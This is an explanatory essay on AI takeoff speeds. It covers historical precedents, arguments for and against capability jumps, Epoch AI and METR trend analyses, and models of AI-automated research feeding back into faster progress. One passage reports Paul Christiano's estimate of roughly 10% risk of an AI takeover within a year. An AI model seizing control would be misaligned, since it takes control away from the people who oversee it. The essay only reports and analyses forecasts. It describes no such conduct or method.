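The change looks quite different in price, because the first nuclear weapons were not obviously cheaper than conventional explosives for the same yield. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates, in 2014 dollars, that one more bomb of the 1945 type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including the cost of the whole wartime project. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. These figures are not enough to show that nuclear weapons continued a smooth trend in explosive yield per dollar, as some people conclude, because AI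 Impacts found no long series of earlier prices and its conventional figures cover only the explosive material, not complete bombs.

Defenders of the stepwise view can reply that yield per dollar is the wrong measure, because energy per weight made it possible for a single aircraft to destroy a city. After any sudden event, someone who tries enough measures will probably find one that changed smoothly.

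In support of the gradualist view, AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be continuous on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for ways to improve them and find many small ones. This is a good reason to base forecasts on broad measures that many people are trying to improve. It is less reassuring for safety planners, because buyers and defenders care about different things. A bank has to prepare for break-ins, and the ability to break into its network may appear suddenly even while the price of a completed task falls smoothly.

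### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

One argument that AI might be an exception to the historical pattern starts from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans developed science and industry. A small biological change seems to have produced an enormous gain in ability. If AI passes through the same range of ability, a small improvement might take it from roughly chimpanzee level to human level or beyond.

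AI Impacts disputes the inference from human evolution to AI engineering. Evolution did not select for science or industry, so there was no pressure for chimpanzee-sized brains to become fairly good at them. Engineers who wanted those abilities could probably have built such brains. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to the individual brain. This argument is convincing for skills that AI developers already measure and train, such as programming. It is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to improve, which could stay poor for a long time and then improve quickly.

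A second argument for a jump is that AI is missing only one insight. If general intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, researchers may find it in one step, and its value would make the gain huge. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things, yet large jumps remain rare. The argument therefore needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple discoveries tend to cause jumps.

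Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots while at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a more general answer in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best one. If many well-funded people want the technology, somebody will build the worse version first, which leaves few large gains for a single inventor to make.

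AI Impacts illustrates the economics with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in the value a buyer gets for each dollar.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, makes an argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that avoids part of this answer. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.) He argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, while human brains can develop whole new fields of knowledge with nobody to imitate. Much of the cortex seems to use the same learning algorithm, which suggests that the algorithm is fairly simple. Byrnes expects researchers to find an equivalent eventually, though early versions will perform worse than language models and attract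 little attention. Once the new algorithm does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, to need modest computing power and perhaps 30 person-years of further research at most.

Christiano's argument is weakest in this situation, because it assumes that many people are already searching in the right place. Byrnes treats nuclear weapons as a precedent. A few years before their first use, even physicists generally thought they were impossible, and governments spent heavily as soon as they took the idea seriously. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that scientists discovered the possibility only after the weapons were already worth building.

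But a new algorithm would also have to compete with existing AI. AI Impacts notes that a new audio player spreads to many computers without causing a jump, because it replaces players that are only slightly worse. Similarly, the better language models become, the less a new algorithm would add when it first overtook them. Byrnes's argument still holds only if the algorithm then keeps improving very quickly. Past trends in language models cannot show whether it would, because they contain no information about an algorithm nobody has built.

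AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments it examined justified expecting a large jump in AI, but it left the question open.

### Why "slow" takeoff is still fast

Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* cites this definition while arguing that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts that people rely on too much.

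The word "slow" is misleading. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If a one-year doubling followed immediately, output would quadruple in five years, compared with about 47 years at the present rate.

Growth can also accelerate without limit in a slow takeoff. A hyperbolic curve takes four years to double when eight years remain before its end date, and one year when two years remain. The four-year doubling therefore ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so the curve meets Christiano's definition.

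One of the essay's headings, which Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in a later debate, is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The reasoning is that in a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems transform the economy before superintelligence arrives, while in a fast takeoff, the economy may look fairly ordinary until shortly before the jump. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should therefore expect larger effects from AI in the near future.

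### Christiano's view in November 2026

By November 2026, Christiano thought superintelligence might be very close. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year at closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen.

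Mathematics helped change Christiano's mind. He pointed to hundreds of results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In a Toronto lecture, he argued that October's advances surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning saw a similar surge (*AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, BetaKit, 2026). He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but said it also attracts much more investment.

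This forecast is compatible with Christiano's gradualism about AI ability. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that his main short-term concern is AI systems doing more and more of the work of AI development. Each system could then be only a little better than the last while the improvements came faster and faster. AI Impacts had made the same distinction, saying that such a feedback loop is not strictly a jump but could look much like one to people living through it. Mowshowitz comments that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is close to one he might have given in 2016.

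The forecast is harder to reconcile with the 2018 definition of slow takeoff. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years. If a four-year doubling began at the end of 2026, it would finish at the end of 2030, and the takeoff would count as slow only if no one-year doubling began before then. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output began to double every year soon afterwards, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, even if AI ability had never jumped. It would be slow only if the largest economic effects took about three more years to appear.

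## What capability measurements show

Developers have released enough AI models since 2022 for researchers to look for jumps and trend breaks in measured AI capabilities. They have found one clear acceleration, which began when reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and one probable jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That jump was equal to a few months of earlier progress.

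### Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks on one scale, and the fourth combined the problems in WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, in the same way. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

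Steady progress gives a straight line on all four measures. Epoch AI compared that line with seven alternatives, where $t$ is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for all others | A jump, a trend break or both |
| Broken line | A straight line with at most one bend | A trend break at a date the fitting program chooses |
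| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Very mild acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | The yearly gain grows by a fixed amount |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | The yearly gain grows, at an adjustable pace |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | The yearly gain grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | The score becomes infinite at date $t_0$ |

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores. They then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until they reached the end of the record. They chose the six-month window in advance,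 as a compromise between predicting usefully far ahead and having only a short record to work with.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best across these three measures. Reasoning models started above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast, so the best description is a jump and a trend break. For the time horizon, this means exponential growth at one rate followed by exponential growth at a higher rate, and does not imply that growth was still accelerating in 2026.

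The split between reasoning models and other models was made in hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a forecaster in June of that year could not have drawn a separate line for such models. The cause of the break is less certain than its date because, as Epoch AI notes, developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

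More frequent releases can look like faster progress, because each new record arrives sooner. To guard against this, Epoch AI analyzed four versions of the data. One included only record-setting models, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, one holding it flat between records and the other connecting records with a straight line. The main conclusions held in all four.

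WeirdML V2 was the only measure that showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. This may be because developers did not train their models for such a restrictive setting. But the WeirdML record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

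The uneven spacing that Nguyen and Fithian found in the time-horizon scale probably did not create the acceleration. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the models after it were still moving through the easy part of the scale, which ends at about 30 minutes. The uneven spacing would therefore have made early progress look too fast, which is the opposite of the pattern Epoch AI found.

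### Why several curves fit almost equally well

The reasoning split predicted best overall, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch AI tested how stable each ranking was by removing one model, or a tenth of the daily record, and comparing the curves again. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

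Three invented indices show why the curves are so hard to tell apart. The first starts at 0 and gains 10 points a year for two years, then 20 points a year. The second follows the quadratic $5t+2.5t^2$, and the third follows the hyperbola $480/(8-t)-60$, with $t$ in years. All three start at 0, reach 20 after two years and reach 60 after four.

| Year | Two straight lines | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
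|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 37.5 | 36 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 4.5 | 70 | 73 | 77 |
| 7 | 120 | 158 | 420 |

For the first four years, the three indexes stay within about 4 points of each other, a difference that ordinary scatter between models could hide. At year 4.5 they are within 7 points. By year 7 the hyperbola is three and a half times as high as the straight lines, and it becomes infinite at year 8.

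A test of predictions six months ahead can therefore reject steady progress much more easily than it can identify the kind of acceleration. Identifying it is even harder with so little data, since Epoch AI's first fits used only four or five models and a hyperbola has three adjustable parameters. The result is good evidence that progress sped up, but a prediction for 2029 based on one of the curves depends mostly on which curve is chosen.

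### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic plotted its models' scores on its own version of the ECI. The scores had followed a straight line for years, but Mythos Preview was well above it.

Anthropic's estimates of the change in slope depend on where the break comes. If it comes at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, 1.9 times the old rate. If it comes at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, 4.3 times the old rate.

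These estimates differ so much because they divide almost the same rise by different lengths of time. Opus 4.5 came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 about two months before. An index gains about 11 points in four and a half months at 28.8 points a year, or in two months at 67.4 points a year. Both estimates depend heavily on a single new model, so neither is a reliable guide to the speed of later progress. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

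The size of the rise is easier to estimate. On Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 scores roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes

$$\frac{8}{15.7}\approx0.51\text{ years},$$

or about six months. Two months had actually passed, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, which on this scale would be about 157 points.

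Both methods show a jump worth months of earlier progress, but the steeper slope gives a larger figure. Two months at 4.3 times the old rate equal about 8.6 months at the old rate, which is about six and a half months ahead of trend. The figures differ because the fitted line climbs 11 points, while the scores on the graph are only about 8 points apart. Scores read off a graph may be wrong by a point or two. A fitted line also need not pass through every score, and if Opus 4.6 was above the line, the line had further to climb.

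Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend line. Mythos Preview was still the stronger model, so the best available capability had not fallen, but the new rate did not yet apply to all of Anthropic's models. Mythos Preview could have been an outlier, a lasting jump or the start of a faster trend, and it would take results from later models to tell which it was.

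By November, METR had gained access to scores of unreleased Anthropic models to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that progress was running at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. He concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in speed, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

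A jump and a moderately faster trend may both have occurred. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with several alternative trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores quite well. If that is right, part of the apparent change in speed was a one-off gain. The post also compares two unreleased models with public models of the same date, which seem to be versions of the same systems. The scores in each pair differ by less than 2 points, so a rise of 8 points exceeds this kind of variation. But dprkay judged the lines by eye and did not test their predictions as Epoch AI had done. The public evidence is not enough to determine how much the jump and the faster trend each contributed.

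### A plateau forecast that failed

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's time horizons supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it is steepest, was 6 June 2025, so on this account growth had already begun to slow.

The fitted S-shaped curve implies a low ceiling, roughly five hours at most. Such a curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, when the curve was already more than halfway up. The curve missed the measured horizons by only about five minutes on average, so its ceiling should not be much more than twice GPT-5's horizon.

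The next models exceeded that ceiling almost immediately. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the preprint, and METR published its measurement eleven days after that date. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, but even its lower end, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

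Ge and colleagues also made a more cautious forecast from a model that multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for base ability and one for reasoning. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have been just under seven hours on that date. Both curves would have passed their midpoints by then, so neither could double again, and the horizon would have to stay below four times that length, or about 27 hours. News reports put METR's November measurements at about a work week, or 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then, but the second forecast also seems to have been too low.

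The S-shaped curve looked better than it was partly because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the newest models dominated this result because they had the longest horizons. An error of 20% is less than a minute for GPT-4 and 27 minutes for GPT-5. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

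There is also a more basic difficulty with forecasting a plateau. Let $h=\gamma\,\sigma(x)$ be an S-shaped curve with ceiling $\gamma$, where $x$ rises steadily with time. Long before the inflection point, the curve is almost identical to the exponential $\gamma e^x$. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\gamma\,\sigma(x)}{\gamma e^x}=1-\frac{h}{\gamma}.$$

A model at one tenth of the ceiling is therefore only 10% below the exponential, and a single time horizon is uncertain by much more than that. METR gives the same reason for distrusting such fits, noting that small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

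Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they mainly wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. The later measurements count against the ceilings they estimated, but growth could still level off at a higher one.

### Tests near their ceiling

METR could not use its time-horizon chart to check the jump that Anthropic had reported. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

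A jump in capability may not show up on a test where scores are already near the maximum. If one model solves every task, a much better model will get the same score.

The same test can also create the appearance of a jump, because the estimate comes to depend on a handful of difficult tasks. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of 16 hours each, and that METR's formula applies with a slope of $\beta=1$. The estimated horizon for a model that solves a share $p$ of these tasks is

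$$h=16\times2^{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)}\text{ hours}.$$

A model that solves five of the ten tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. A model that solves eight has a horizon of 42 hours, and the ninth success adds 31 hours, bringing it to 73. If the model solves all ten, the formula gives no finite answer. METR's real estimates also use shorter tasks, which makes them more stable, but those tasks provide little information about a model that nearly always solves them.

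The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that it was this wide because the task suite was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, so the measurement was compatible with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold gain.

The human completion times behind the scale are also uncertain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no usable human measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Throughout,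 however, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, their times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

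After its test became saturated, METR added harder tasks and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR found recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

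METR's earlier chart had shown a doubling time of about four months, which multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies it by 10. The two doubling times differ by only a tenth, which is about the largest change ErnestScribbler found by varying the analysis, so the difference is weak evidence of further acceleration. The November figures fit an exponential much faster than the seven-month doubling that METR first reported for 2019 to 2025.

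Replacing the tasks can make a change in the test look like a change in the models. METR faced this problem in January 2026, when it introduced a larger suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new horizons generally stayed within the old confidence intervals. This suggests that the suites agree on models both could measure well, but it does not show whether horizons of 40 hours on the November tasks are comparable with horizons of a few hours on the old ones.

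### Progress on ordinary work

Both main yardsticks lean towards tasks whose answers a computer can check. To find out whether AI improves in the same way at other work, Mertens, Thompson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined a much broader set of tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from failure to success on a small group of tasks. In a "rising tide", it improves more gradually on many tasks at once.

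The effect of a longer time horizon depends on how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, the model improves rapidly on tasks near the horizon and little on others. If it hardly falls, the model improves on short and long tasks together.

MIT researchers took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. In more than 17,000 evaluations, workers from those occupations judged whether the AI's output was good enough to use. The results looked much more like broad, gradual improvement than sudden breakthroughs. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of about 12 percentage points a year.

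The study is good evidence against sudden change across office work in that period, which included the first reasoning models. It is also compatible with the acceleration Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics. But its results are preliminary and cover only work that a model can do in text. They also end before Mythos Preview, so they cannot show whether the jump in Anthropic's index extended to ordinary jobs.

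METR's November update looked at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We therefore can't infer much from a time horizon of a work week about how well models do such tasks, even much shorter ones.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader case against the time horizon, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. He converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models as of 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for its real research tasks was about 12 minutes. Naam adds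 that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predicted.

Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam converted one index into another, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth are, no model can reach 80% success. METR had also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that other fields show similar exponential trends at very different levels. A lower level on real work is therefore unsurprising and does not refute exponential growth. Slower growth would be a more serious objection, but four months of data from one company are too little to establish it.

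Epoch AI found a similar gap on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

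## Whether AI that does AI research makes growth explosive

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If better models speed up the research that produces better models, progress could keep accelerating without any single breakthrough. Measurements so far suggest that Anthropic's progress has sped up once. This could be the early stage of such a feedback loop or the result of a one-time improvement in training methods.

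### The feedback loop

Each turn of the loop begins when a company trains a model and runs many copies of it to do AI research. The copies write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This work improves the software, which here includes training methods, data and network design, and the company uses the improved software to train the next model. The new model does better research or needs less computation to do it, so the same chips produce more research in the next turn.

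In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asks whether this loop could keep accelerating progress while the amount of hardware stays fixed. The answer depends on whether the growing supply of AI research labour outweighs diminishing returns, which arise because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Forethought points out that ordinary improvements are enough if they come faster and faster, without any jumps in ability.

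### Doublings that take less and less time

Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a limited time:

$$12\,(1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots)=\frac{12}{1-0.8}=60\text{ months}.$$

| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Software compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
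| 1st | 12 months | 12 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 9.6 months | 21.6 | 4 times |
| 5th | 4.9 months | 40.3 | 32 times |
| 10th | 1.6 months | 53.6 | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 5 days | 59.3 | about a million times |
| 30th | 14 hours | 59.9 | about a billion times |

If every doubling took 12 months, software would improve 32-fold in 60 months. In the shrinking series, it improves 32-fold in 40 months and a thousandfold in 54.

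Whether doublings shrink depends on the returns to research, written $r$ here. This is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If $r=1.5$, each doubling of software requires $2^{1/1.5}\approx1.59$ times as much research as the last. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes only $1.59/2\approx0.79$ times as long. In general, if $d_n$ is the length of the $n$th doubling,

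$$\frac{d_{n+1}}{d_n}=2^{1/r-1}.$$

If $r=1$, the extra labour exactly makes up for the extra difficulty, and growth stays exponential. If $r=0.7$, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. The formula assumes that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work. If they do, doubling times shrink more slowly.

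Forethought estimates the returns by comparing past improvement in software with past growth in research effort. It estimates that language models' efficiency doubles about every six months, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, so $r$ is probably above 1.

The six-month figure is a compromise between two uncertain estimates. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. If research effort doubled every nine months (an invented figure), $r$ would be 1.5 for an efficiency doubling time of six months, 1.1 for eight months and 0.6 for 14 months. The uncertainty in the data is therefore large enough to reverse the conclusion.

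### The time one cycle takes

Software cannot double every 14 hours if training the model needed for the next doubling takes weeks. Ord examines this limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Growth can become infinite at a definite date only if the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time stays fixed, growth cannot become infinite at a definite date, however large the gain per cycle.

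Suppose each cycle brings one doubling and takes at least three months. The series above reaches that minimum after seven doublings, about 47 months from the start. From then on, software doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth of 16-fold a year.

Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed cycle time if the proportional gain per cycle keeps rising. Software that started at level 2 and squared its level every cycle would go to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Each new model would improve on its predecessor by a larger factor, and Ord warns that society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate strength.

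Ord also shows that shrinking doubling times do not always lead to infinity. If $A$ is the level of AI and $\dot A$ its rate of growth, the equation

$$\dot A=A\log A$$

gives doublings whose lengths shrink roughly like 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The sum of that series has no limit, so growth never reaches infinity at any date. This is little comfort to planners, because the series fits 100 doublings into about 62 months.

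Software on a given set of chips presumably has some maximum efficiency, and progress would slow as the software approached it. Ord argues that a hyperbola can still be a good model of the period before that. The practical effect depends on how many doublings occur before something interrupts them.

Companies may be able to shorten the cycle. Forethought names long training runs and a fixed supply of chips for experiments as the two main obstacles, and suggests that more efficient algorithms could ease both. If training became eight times as efficient, a company could train an equally strong model in about 11 days instead of three months. But it would have to give up the stronger model that three months of training could now produce.

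### Why more copies are not enough

Ord notes that models like Forethought's describe an explosion of labour, since they count how many AI researchers the chips can run but not how able each one is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given number of chips produces on those tasks. If only the total amount of labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, considers this implausible.

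Greater efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because people must still do the tasks that AI cannot. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the human researchers would produce alone. The number $\sigma$ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The maximum is then about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them.

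Greater AI capability alone does not make growth explosive either, but for a different reason. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers and its chips can do the work of 300 more. Its total output cannot exceed that of 400 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do, because the company would only be spreading the same computing power over more tasks.

So an explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), mainly from METR's time horizons. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli also ran many simulations with random combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them.

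The 49% reflects how uncertain existing data leave the answer within this model. It is not the chance of an explosion by some date, because a simulation counts even if its acceleration would be very slow. If capability were not the limit, parallel work caused no duplication and the first doubling took 12 months, infinitely many doublings would take about 23 years with returns of 1.07 and just under three years with returns of 2.52.

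The model also covers the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips needed for experiments and training. A shortage of the latter could prevent an explosion in cases where the simulations show one. However, companies keep adding chips and staff, so real progress could accelerate for years even if the software loop could not sustain itself.

Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that progress differ about tenfold, so better measurements would help more than any other data.

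### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the loop had begun to affect a real company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

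METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

The result depends on the method, and other choices gave figures from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising.

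AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which was based on benchmark scores. METR was unsure how closely those scores tracked ability in real work.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and with AI's help it is 1.9 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

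Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the removals included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check that either. METR considered much of the removed evidence open to several interpretations.

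### Other explanations for the steeper slope

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. The overall ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend became about twice as steep only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the field, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic may have gained the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

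This could also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included all developers. The earlier trend for all developers already contained OpenAI's acceleration, so the later acceleration would look smaller by comparison. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation works only if Anthropic began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale well after that.

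METR's account partly agrees with this one, since it allows for other causes in late 2025, but the two differ over what has kept the pace high since then. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's early 2026 results, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. A company can multiply that share by ten only while it is small. dprkay thinks it is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If the pace holds after the share stops growing, that would strengthen the case that AI is sustaining it.

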